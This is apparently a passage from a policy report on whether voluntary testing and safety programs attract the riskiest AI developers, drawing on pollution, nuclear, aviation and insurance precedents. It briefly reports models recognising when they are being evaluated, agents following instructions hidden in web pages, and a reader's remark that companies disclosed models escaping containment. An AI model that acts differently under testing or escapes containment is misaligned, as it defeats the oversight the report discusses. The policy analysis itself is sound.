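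The pledges more clearly influenced what these rules contain than whether they exist. The EU, for example, was already working on its AI Act when the White House announced its first commitments.

The pledges may also have helped companies delay regulation. Signatories of the White House commitments agreed to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that discussions about safety had still not gained meaningful traction at the federal level. A company that expects a costly law has good reason to offer a cheaper voluntary measure, as in Segerson and Miceli's model, and a public promise can make legislation look less urgent. The first American testing agreements came in August 2024, when California lawmakers were about to vote on an AI safety bill (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration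 with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024).

A company that gains time by making a voluntary commitment can later drop it. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which pledged in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped that pledge in 2025.

But the timing of the testing agreements does not prove that they affected the vote in California, and federal legislation might have stalled even without any pledges. Anthropic blames the stall on a political climate that favors competitiveness and growth. Records showing that legislators dropped or softened a bill because of a pledge would be much stronger evidence.

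Pledges could also have delayed a law and then supplied its text. The harm would depend on how the industry's version compared with what legislators would otherwise have written. With a median score of 18%, the typical framework is probably a weak model for a law.

### The records that would settle it

Researchers studying the White House accord of September 2026 could still collect the kinds of data that Wang and colleagues lacked. An auditor could record which of the promised practices each signatory had in place in September, and do the same for Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign. Confidential access would also let the auditor check whether a company follows practices it does not disclose.

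For government testing, the most useful record would be a list of the weaknesses the developer already knew about, sealed before the testers began. If the developer listed 20 weaknesses and the testers found 10, of which 5 were on the list, the testers would have found 5 that the developer had missed.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain. The developer had found half of the weaknesses that the testers found. If the teams searched independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, the developer's 20 would be about half of the total, or about 40 weaknesses in all. Together the teams found 25, so about 15 would remain. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to miss the weaknesses that are hardest to find. The record should also include when the developer fixed each weakness and whether anyone tested the fix.

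The US government asked companies not to give UK AISI new models before release. This request kept models from British testers for reasons unrelated to how careful each developer was, so it gives researchers another way to estimate the effect. They could compare the safeguards of models released while the request was in force with those of models the same companies released before and after. They would have to test every model equally hard, because flaws in unexamined models go unrecorded. They would also need to know which models CAISI tested during that period.

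## How far does the evidence from pollution programs carry over to AI?

Nobody has yet collected such records for AI, so the best evidence on voluntary programs still comes from factories. It suggests that these programs usually have modest effects, and that their rewards and checks influence which firms join. AI differs from pollution in several ways, some of which make this conclusion look too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

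### Incident counts

AI's closest equivalent to the Toxics Release Inventory is a handful of public incident databases, which rely mainly on news reports. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three of them and counted 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026. They compared 1,901 of these with the filings that companies must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In half of the cases, the company's filings before and after the incident did not mention that type of risk. Companies that had only deployed an AI system were the least likely to have disclosed the type of risk beforehand. They had done so in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had supplied the system.

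The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. This does not show that OpenAI is careless, because a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents and how widely they use a system, as well as how often it causes harm per use (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

A search of one database found two records for 2024 and twelve for 2025 of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. The twelve were estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, so some records must stand for thousands of cases. One record draws on a statement OpenAI made about its own users.

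A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them raises its own count of reported problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies this bias in the misuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, which depend on how much each company invests in detection. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events involving AI agents. In 285 of them, researchers reported a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack, and only five of these involved actual harm. A developer that invites researchers to test its agents will tend to have more records than one that does not.

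If members of testing programs search harder for problems than other developers do, incident counts will make the members look more dangerous, and a program that works may look useless. Researchers had a similar worry about Responsible Care, but plants outside that program were still legally required to report.

### Benchmark scores

Safety benchmarks avoid part of this problem, because researchers can put the same prompts to a member's model and a non-member's. But the scores depend heavily on how the answers are graded. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the automated grader from each, and tested every combination on 13 open-weight models. One benchmark's grader marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, while another's marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe.

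The combinations were more consistent in ranking the safest and least safe models. One model always ranked among the three safest, and two models that had lost their tendency to refuse requests always ranked among the four least safe. Between these extremes, the rank of a model adapted for finance ranged over nine places. Benchmarks like these could identify a developer with almost no safeguards, which may be the most useful thing to know about a non-member, but they could not reliably show which of two ordinary developers was safer.

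Safety rankings also change with the risk being tested. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models through four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Their measure of agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The benchmarks covered different risks, such as obeying a malicious user and following instructions hidden in a web page, so the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. A developer could be careful about one risk and careless about another, which makes it hard to say whether more careful developers are the ones joining voluntary programs.

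Most benchmarks also leave out how often a danger arises and how bad it would be. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-fail rates. In one example, an older Anthropic model refused 98% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95% of hateful or toxic ones. Users make hateful or toxic requests almost three times as often, so the model would give about six times as many harmful answers to them, despite the similar scores. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, writes that frontier models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them, so a good score may be least reliable for the most capable models.

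Poor data make a voluntary program easier to misjudge, even though they don't make it work any worse. Responsible Care looked very successful until researchers used plant-level data to account for differences between members and other firms. Researchers studying voluntary AI programs may lack the data to make the same correction.

### A dozen developers

The pollution studies covered hundreds or thousands of plants. Perhaps a dozen or two companies train frontier models, and Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models.

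Suppose twelve developers each have a 10% yearly chance of a serious accident, and testing halves that chance for the six that join the program. Over ten years, members would have about three accidents on average and the other developers about six. But if testing did nothing and nine accidents happened, members would still have three or fewer of them about a quarter of the time by chance. A decade of data could easily fail to show that the program had halved its members' risk.

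A company usually decides as a whole whether to join a voluntary program, so even a hundred evaluations of two companies' models give researchers only two decisions to study. Learning more about why companies join therefore requires data on more companies, rather than more tests of each one.

Any pattern can also depend on a single firm. For example, the match between CAISI agreements and top grades in the December 2025 *AI Safety Index* depends on two of the eight developers. If agreements had nothing to do with grades, those two would still receive the top two grades one time in 28, and a lower grade for either would have broken the pattern.

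The small number of frontier developers also makes it possible for a government to examine each one in detail, which EPA could not do with 10,000 companies, and means that one new member can add a lot to a program's coverage of risk. For AI developers, a close account of what each company did before and after joining is likely to be more informative than an average across companies. There are enough deployers to use statistical methods, if researchers could find them all.

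### Care and hazard

Calling a developer "already safe" can mean that it has thorough tests and strong safeguards, or that its models are unlikely to do much harm. A developer may be safe in only one of these senses, because a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail. Yu and colleagues note that one might judge GPT-5 worse than the much older GPT-2, which was not capable enough to help anyone design a weapon.

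Anthropic illustrates the problem. It scored highest in the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), but it also built Claude Mythos Preview, which found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Even a careful developer may not know how its customers use its technology. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked about a reported military use of Anthropic's technology in Iran, chief executive Dario Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used.

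Suppose a careful developer's model would cause 300 units of harm a year without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 95% of that. A careless developer's weaker model would cause 10 units, and its safeguards prevent 20%. The careful developer's model still causes 15 units of harm a year, and the careless developer's causes 8. A program that attracted only the careful developer would cover 65% of the remaining harm. If testing halved the careful developer's remaining harm, it would prevent 7.5 units, almost as much as shutting down the careless developer.

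King and Lenox had to separate a firm's size from how cleanly it operated when they studied chemical firms. The 33/50 program covered most of the pollution it targeted because many large emitters joined. AI programs may also cover most of the risk if the careful developers they attract have the most powerful models. Attracting mainly careful developers would then be less of a problem than it first appears.

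The evidence from pollution programs may not fully carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, large emitters often had cheap improvements left to make, while a developer with strong safeguards may have already made the easy ones, although government testers did find new flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic. Second, EPA could add up each company's releases in pounds, but nobody can measure the 300 and the 10 in the example for real developers.

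### One severe accident

Pollution adds up, so a cut at any plant reduces the total. Much of the concern about frontier AI instead involves rare, severe accidents. Suppose four developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, a fifth has a 10% chance, and the accidents are independent. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or 86.5%, so the chance of at least one accident is 13.5%. The table also gives the results if the fifth developer's chance is 50%.

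| | Fifth developer at 10% | Fifth developer at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 13.5% | 52.0% |
| The four safer developers join and halve their risk | 11.8% | 51.0% |
| Only the fifth joins and halves its risk | 8.7% | 28.0% |

In the first column, a program with four of the five developers achieves little more than a third of what a program with only the riskiest developer achieves.

The same would be true of pollution if one plant emitted ten times as much as each of the others. Small risks also nearly add up, since the five chances in the first column sum to 14%, close to the true overall chance of 13.5%. The difference from pollution is clearer in the second column. The four safer developers make the same improvements, but these lower the overall chance by 1 percentage point instead of 1.8, because the fifth developer is so likely to have an accident anyway. If a single accident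 would be catastrophic, careful developers can do little to protect the public while a reckless one keeps operating.

Rare accidents also make it hard to identify the fifth developer. A plant's emissions appear in the register every year, but a developer's clean record is weak evidence of safety. A developer with a 10% yearly risk of an accident has a 35% chance of going ten years without one.

Real accidents may not be independent, because developers use similar methods. A flaw that testers find in one company's model may exist in others, and sharing the finding could make non-members safer too. Rivals may also learn from a disclosure how far ahead a developer is, which could make non-members less safe.

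Some harm from AI does accumulate. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that incident records are more likely to include sudden, alarming events and probably undercount slower harms such as emotional dependence and subtle persuasion. The pollution comparison fits these slower harms better, because every company's improvement reduces the total.

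The chemical industry's safety record may be a better guide to severe AI accidents than its emissions are. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's results suggest that Responsible Care reduced accidents even though it did not reduce pollution, so the emissions studies may understate what a safety program can do. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. But regulators in those industries can ground an airline or shut down a reactor, so a company that ignores a voluntary initiative still has to satisfy the regulator. Few AI developers face a regulator with comparable power.

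### Users who go elsewhere

Cutting one factory's emissions does not usually cause its neighbor to emit more, but a user who can't get help with an attack from a tested AI model can try an untested one.

Open-weight alternatives are only months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap on December 3 at 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The gap in cyberattack skills seems somewhat longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure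 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Some of these models have very weak safeguards. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that only 21% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models came with an acceptable-use policy. Models with fuller safety documentation were no more popular than others, so users do not appear to reward it.

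This evidence shows that users refused by one model can turn to another, but not how many do. The damage depends on how many switch and how well the other model serves them. Suppose a tested model turns away 1,000 attackers who would have succeeded with its help. If 40% of them try an open-weight model and half of those succeed, 200 attacks go ahead and the safeguards prevent the other 80%. If 90% switch and the open-weight model works just as well, the safeguards prevent only 10%.

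For abilities that open-weight models already have, determined attackers are probably closer to the second case. For a new ability, safeguards might hold for several months, giving defenders time to fix their software. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments can no longer keep AI's offensive cyber abilities away from malicious users. That may be true in the long run, but a delay of four to seven months is still valuable if defenders use it.

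Customers with no bad intentions also have reasons to switch to open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading closed one on a capability index and its price at 60% of the closed model's. A testing program could therefore cover a shrinking share of AI use even if no member left.

When users switch models, evaluations would also be distorted, because switching makes a program's benefit look larger than it is, whereas improvement among non-members could hide the benefit in the pollution studies. In the first case above, attacks using the tested model fall by 1,000 and attacks using the open-weight model rise by 200. Comparing the two models would suggest that the program prevented 1,200 attacks, when it prevented 800.

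### The case for and against the comparison

The best argument that pollution programs are a misleading guide to AI is that an AI developer may not know about a flaw until an outside tester finds it, whereas a company in the 33/50 program usually knew what it released and could work out how to release less. Joining could therefore change the behavior of a developer that was already careful, as it did when CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent. AI also changes much faster than chemical plants. Researchers followed some factories for more than a decade, but an estimate of how testing affected one generation of models may not apply to the next.

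The argument for applying the pollution evidence to AI is that companies face a similar decision about whether to join. Polluters and AI developers both know more about their own risks than outsiders do, can refuse to take part, and may get credit for work they had already done. Some Seoul signatories have broken their pledges without any formal penalty, as some companies in 33/50 did. The environmental programs covered businesses as different as chemical plants, electric utilities and ski resorts. If rewards and enforcement affected who joined across such different industries, they probably affect which AI developers join too.

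The second argument is more convincing about who joins, and the first is more convincing about what joining does. Estimates of how much a pollution program cut emissions, whether zero or 45%, can't be used to predict how much testing will reduce the risk from AI. But anyone who cites AI companies' membership, or members' better scores, as proof that a program works needs to explain why their comparison is more reliable than the one that made Responsible Care look successful.

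## Which design features bring in the riskiest developers and deployers?

Most voluntary AI programs offer every member the same credential and do not penalize developers that stay out. Changing these terms could change which developers join, but features that attract hazardous developers do not necessarily make them safer. Some features that make members safer also give hazardous developers a reason to stay away.

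### A charge for staying out

Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, designed a tax that uses adverse selection to bring firms into a certification program. It suits a government that knows an industry's total pollution but not how much each firm contributes. A firm can pay to have its emissions certified and then pay tax on what it emits. Otherwise it pays a charge based on the average emissions of uncertified firms. The cleanest firms certify first because the average overstates their emissions. When they leave the uncertified group, its average rises, and so does the charge.

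Suppose five developers have hazards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the tax is 1 per unit of hazard. The default charge starts at 3, the average for all five.

| Round | Default charge | Who certifies if it is free | Who certifies if it costs 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Developers 1 and 2 | Developers 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 4 | Developer 3 | Developer 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | Developer 4 | Nobody |
| 4 | 5 | Developer 5 pays 5 either way | |

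If certification costs 0.75, the process stops in the third round because developer 4 would pay 4.75 with a certificate and 4.5 without one. Developers 4 and 5 stay out with 9 of the 15 units of hazard, so the program covers only 40% of the risk. A program that offered only a badge might attract the same three members, but here the two holdouts pay 4.5 each and can lower their bills by becoming safer. For example, developer 5 would pay 3.75 if it cut its hazard to 3 and certified.

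A higher default would bring in the holdouts. The European Union's draft rules for a carbon charge on imports, which Cicala and colleagues quote, set the default for foreign producers at the average for their country and product plus a mark-up. In the five-developer example, a 20% mark-up would bring in everyone, because the last developer would pay 6 without a certificate and 5.75 with one.

Ordinary unraveling depends on customers noticing which firms are silent, whereas the government imposes a default charge whether or not customers notice.

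The evidence for this design comes from Cicala and colleagues' simulations of methane emissions from oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. A tax based on average emissions would cut methane by only about 4%, since a well would pay the same however much it leaked. Taxing each site's own emissions would cut methane by 80%, and they expect the voluntary version to achieve almost the same cut because nearly every site would certify. The 80% is an approximation, and a more exact calculation in their slides implies a cut of 54%.

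The design has had less success in Congress. The US House of Representatives passed a version in 2021, but the final law contained a mandatory charge instead. The Trump administration later repealed the country's first tax on methane, according to Drilled, a climate news outlet. Voluntary certification of "low emissions" gas continued without a default charge. *False Promises* (2025), a fact sheet from the campaign group Oil Change International, reports that certifiers claim to cover as much as 45% of American gas production. It also quotes the International Energy Agency's finding that countries and companies with methane pledges account for 80% of the world's oil and gas, but only about 5% of output demonstrably meets a near-zero standard.

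A default charge can also push the most hazardous firms into markets without one. Cicala and colleagues simulated a carbon charge on Brazilian steel sold to richer countries. Clean producers certified and exported, while dirty ones expanded to supply customers at home, a shift that Cicala and colleagues call "backfilling". When any producer could certify, the program achieved 58.4% of the benefit of an ideal worldwide carbon tax, slightly less than an ordinary import charge (58.9%). A fee that discouraged some producers from certifying raised this to 71.5%. An AI developer that faced a charge in one country could similarly focus on customers in a country without one.

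### What could an AI default be?

A government calculates the default by subtracting the certified firms' emissions from the industry's total and averaging the remainder over the other firms. Nobody knows the total hazard from AI, so an agency would have to guess the default. If it chose 2 in the example and never raised it, only developer 1 would certify. A default of 8 would lead all five to certify, but a harmless start-up that could not afford the tests would pay as if it were more dangerous than any of the five.

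The design also assumes that firms know their own hazards, but a developer that wrongly believed its models were safe would still be eager to certify. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes AI as a young industry with overconfident, optimistic founders.

The charge could be an insurance premium instead of a tax, with insurers setting an untested developer's premium as if its record were poor. This would work only if developers had to carry insurance or their customers insisted on it, since untested developers could otherwise go without it.

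A legislature could instead require courts to presume, after a serious accident, that a developer that had skipped testing was negligent unless it could show otherwise. This would influence a developer only if it expected an accident and had enough money to pay the damages. A company with $1 billion in assets loses the same $1 billion whether it causes $2 billion of damage or $50 billion. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". The presumption would therefore have the least influence on small developers willing to risk everything.

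Governments could also refuse to buy from untested developers. That would matter to a company with many public contracts, but not to DeepSeek, which is unlikely to sell to American agencies. Developers that give their models away are hard to pressure in any of these ways, because they may have no sales to tax or lose. The EU scrutinizes companies that refuse its Code more closely, but only if they offer models in Europe.

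### Auditors whom the company does not choose

A developer that seeks certification to get a lower charge has an incentive to look for a lenient auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants must submit an annual environmental audit.

Under the ordinary system, plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical plant in the study cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently never took the measurements.

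Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a reformed system for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a randomly chosen 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

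The table compares auditors' readings of particulates, an air pollutant, with the engineers' at the same sites. It gives the share of each group's readings that were 75% to 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Engineers' readings just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audits | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors in that system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut false reports by about 80%, even among auditors who worked under both systems at once, so better auditors cannot explain the result.

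The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the plants with the highest readings polluted less. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

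The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It also found no evidence that honest auditing increases participation. In the first year, 70% of plants in the reformed system and 74% of other plants submitted an audit. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The audits were compulsory, but some plants disputed whether the rule applied to them and others had closed.

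The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire their own auditors, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. They could instead pay into a common fund that assigned the auditors and hired a separate team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeat tests should be easier to interpret for AI than for factories, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day, while both teams can test a saved copy of the same model. Finding enough auditors would be harder, because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model and some already work closely with the companies they would judge.

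An AI developer that joined a voluntary program to deflect criticism can also leave if the audits become too honest. Leaving, like expulsion, would not make the developer safer, so a program that adopts stricter audits also needs a penalty for leaving.

Regulatory enforcement affects whether members of a voluntary program keep their commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. It may therefore be easier to persuade the riskiest developers to sign up than to get them to follow through.

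### Entry standards and tiers

A program can avoid shielding poor performers by refusing to admit them, as EPA's Performance Track did. If only developers with a hazard of 2 or less may join, the program in the example has two members and covers 3 of the 15 units of hazard. This limit also gives developer 5 no incentive to improve, because it would be excluded even if it halved its hazard.

Tiers could let such a developer join. The lowest tier might only require a developer to let testers examine its models and to fix the serious flaws they find. Higher tiers would require stronger safeguards and offer larger rewards. Developer 5 could start in the lowest tier and gain something each time it improved.

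The lowest tier would need to offer something other than a public badge, such as free testing or early warning of flaws found in similar models. Otherwise, customers who don't know how the tiers differ might assume every member is safe, and a careless developer could join just to look safe. If a program rewards improvement instead of a fixed standard, developers have a reason to look bad when they join. Testers would have to measure the starting point themselves, preferably using models the developer had already released.

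Low entry requirements also help small companies. The research organization RAND studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and it warns that overly strict security rules for AI could create barriers for small firms.

### How nuclear operators all came to join

Every American nuclear operator, including the worst performers, takes part in the industry's peer-review program. Power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operated or was building a commercial reactor in the United States had been a member continuously since then.

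INPO's teams visit each plant periodically and compare it with standards that are often stricter than the law. The teams include staff from other companies' plants, who take home what they learn. Each plant receives a written report and a numerical score, both confidential. But INPO shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session at a yearly conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

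If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never needed to do so by 2007, but it noted that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance. The operators have authorized their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to read INPO's evaluations. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, a plant's rating affects both its premium and its coverage.

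Nuclear plant operators also have a financial interest in one another's safety, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires each of them to contribute if an accident anywhere in the industry costs more than private insurance will cover. Reddy argues in a blog post on insurance and AI liability that this gave every operator a strong incentive to monitor the others.

The industry's record improved. In the early 1980s, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2007, most plants had none, and the median output was above 91%. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level.

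INPO reported these figures itself, and because every operator is a member, there are no non-members to compare with. Three Mile Island gave every operator a reason to improve, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting all of them throughout. Peer review also missed problems. In 2002, operators learned of serious damage to the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose owner had been an INPO member all along. INPO attributed the damage partly to a poor safety culture.

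AI developers could copy INPO's visits and private rankings fairly easily. There are fewer of them than the 27 members INPO had in 2007, and they already share some expertise through the Frontier Model Forum. But no insurer can make it hard for a developer to operate by refusing to cover it, and no law makes Anthropic or Google help pay for an accident at xAI. According to the CSIS presentation, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. An AI body would have trouble gaining authority this way while its least cooperative members could leave.

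Competition is another obstacle. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, which is easier to promise when their reactors serve different regions. AI developers sell to the same customers, and safety reports could reveal who is ahead, as in Ding's model. Even advocates of voluntary initiatives see a role for the state. Simpson and colleagues, who drew lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation, address five of their seven recommendations to industry groups and the other two to national regulators.

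### Confidential reports in aviation

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes using it after entering restricted airspace by mistake. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to "remain clear", and he thought the controller had cleared him to enter. Nothing bad happened, but the same confusion could have caused a collision.

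Pilots have good reasons to report to NASA, which protects their identities and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports promptly also gets limited immunity for an unintentional violation. NASA keeps individual reports confidential but publishes the lessons in a database and bulletins that any pilot can read.

Immunity should appeal most to the people with the most violations to report, which makes it a promising way to reach risky AI developers. The value of immunity depends on the chance that someone else will discover the violation. Suppose an incident would cost a developer 100 in fines and lawsuits if someone else discovered it, and reporting it costs 10 in staff time and embarrassment. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance of discovery, immunity is worth 5, less than the cost of reporting, so the developer stays silent. At a 30% chance, immunity is worth 30 and the developer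 reports.

Pilots know that air traffic controllers may have seen what they did. A reader of the CircleID article pointed out that AI has no equivalent outside observer, since the public often learns of an incident only when the company chooses to disclose it. The reader also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity soon after several disclosed that their models had escaped containment.

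*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that aviation has mandatory occurrence reporting as well as voluntary reporting, so it doesn't rely on volunteers for its most serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate, and argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

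Technology companies have proposed something similar for AI. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) asked for comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) that would let organizations learn confidentially from AI security incidents. More than 120 organizations support the proposal, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to security concerns.

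SAFE lacks two things that make aviation reporting attractive: a neutral public body to receive the reports, as NASA does, and legal protection for those who report. The participating organizations would run SAFE themselves, with governments as "non-controlling observers", and an industry group can't grant immunity from the law. Companies with good security teams can meet SAFE's deadlines and learn a lot from other members' reports. A careless company has little reason to join, because it would take on new duties without gaining legal protection. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also looks to aviation and nuclear power for ideas on sharing information, but says the AI field is still at an early stage in developing such channels.

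### Liability shields

A safe harbor legally protects companies that meet stated conditions. California's SB 813, still pending in April 2026, would create a commission to license private verification organizations, which could then grant liability benefits to the AI companies they verified, according to Thomas.

Developers that expect the most lawsuits gain the most from legal protection, so a safe harbor should attract hazardous developers. Lighter enforcement seems to have attracted heavily inspected companies to the EPA's 33/50 program in the same way. Protection from lawsuits also gives developers less reason to be careful.

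Suppose a developer causes harm of 10 a year and pays for 60% of it, so victims bear the other 4. A safe harbor reduces the developer's share to 20%. If verification halves the harm to 5, the developer pays 1 and victims still bear 4. If verification is lax and the developer becomes careless, harm might rise to 12, of which victims would bear 9.6. Both versions attract the same developer, so the program's value depends on the verifier, and a verifier that competes for customers has a reason to be lenient.

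Thomas discusses a related proposal to solve this problem with a shared penalty. Developers would join private governing bodies certified by the government, and members would lose their shield if another member's failure caused the body to lose its certification. Members would then have good reason to insist on strict standards, but also to turn away the riskiest applicants, which brings back the problem with strict entry standards. Thomas objects that bodies with few members would create little peer pressure.

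A narrower safe harbor would avoid some of these difficulties. The law could exempt a developer from penalties when it promptly reports a flaw, but keep it fully liable for any damage the flaw causes. The developer would have less to gain from joining but would still have a reason to prevent accidents.

### Bonds

A bond is money that a company deposits and gets back if it behaves well. Unlike a lawsuit, a bond still works if the company later goes bankrupt, because the money is already set aside. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had required about 3% of the plants to provide bank guarantees against future violations.

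In a voluntary program, however, a bond tends to keep out the riskiest developers, who are the most important to reach. Suppose each member deposits $50 million and forfeits it if it has a serious accident within three years. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of an accident expects to lose about $1.5 million, while one with a 10% chance expects to lose about $13.6 million. If membership is worth $10 million to each, only the safer one joins. Adding a $5 million charge for staying out would bring in the riskier one too, because joining would then be worth $15 million to it, more than its expected loss.

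A developer that forfeits a $50 million bond whenever it has an accident has a strong incentive to hide accidents. The program could instead take the bond only if a developer conceals an incident or fails to fix a flaw that testers found. This would also make the bond cheaper for a risky developer willing to be open.

### Insurance

Insurance could combine several of these features. An insurer can charge each developer according to its risk, inspect it, make it bear part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. But coverage also makes accidents cheaper for the company that causes them, which can make it less careful. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout also cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

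Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophic AI accidents that harm people other than the customer, because developers face little market penalty for those. Trout recommends a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, much like the nuclear operators' insurer. Trout would not let a developer set up an insurer that covers only itself, because no other company would then have a stake in that developer's safety. Trout does not expect the shared insurer to form unless the law requires developers to buy coverage. Trout works for a company that insures AI but states in the article that the company did not fund the research.

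Thomas is more doubtful. The pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. The government provides further cover because insurers struggle to insure against catastrophes. An AI disaster could cost far more than $500 million, and an insurer that pays only the first $500 million has limited reason to care whether the total is $1 billion or $100 billion.

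An insurer would also need to know which developers are risky, and it would lack the same data as everyone else. A careful developer might decide that a premium based on guesswork was too high and go without coverage, as in Akerlof's account of health insurance for older people. Mandatory coverage would keep both careful and risky developers in the pool, and the insurer could learn about them from inspections and claims. But claims for rare disasters would come too late to help it set the first premiums.

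### Testing without consent

Some developers will turn down any offer, but outsiders can still test their models after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. A program could therefore publish results for every important model, so that refusing to join would not keep a developer's results private. It could still give developers a reason to join, for example by telling members about a flaw privately and giving them time to fix it before publication.

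This would help with two of the problems described above. Published tests raise the chance that outsiders will discover a flaw, which makes immunity for reporting it more valuable. They also give an agency some basis for setting a default charge, since it could use a non-member's actual scores instead of guessing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) makes a related argument that letting outside experts check developers' claims would push less cautious developers to invest more in safety.

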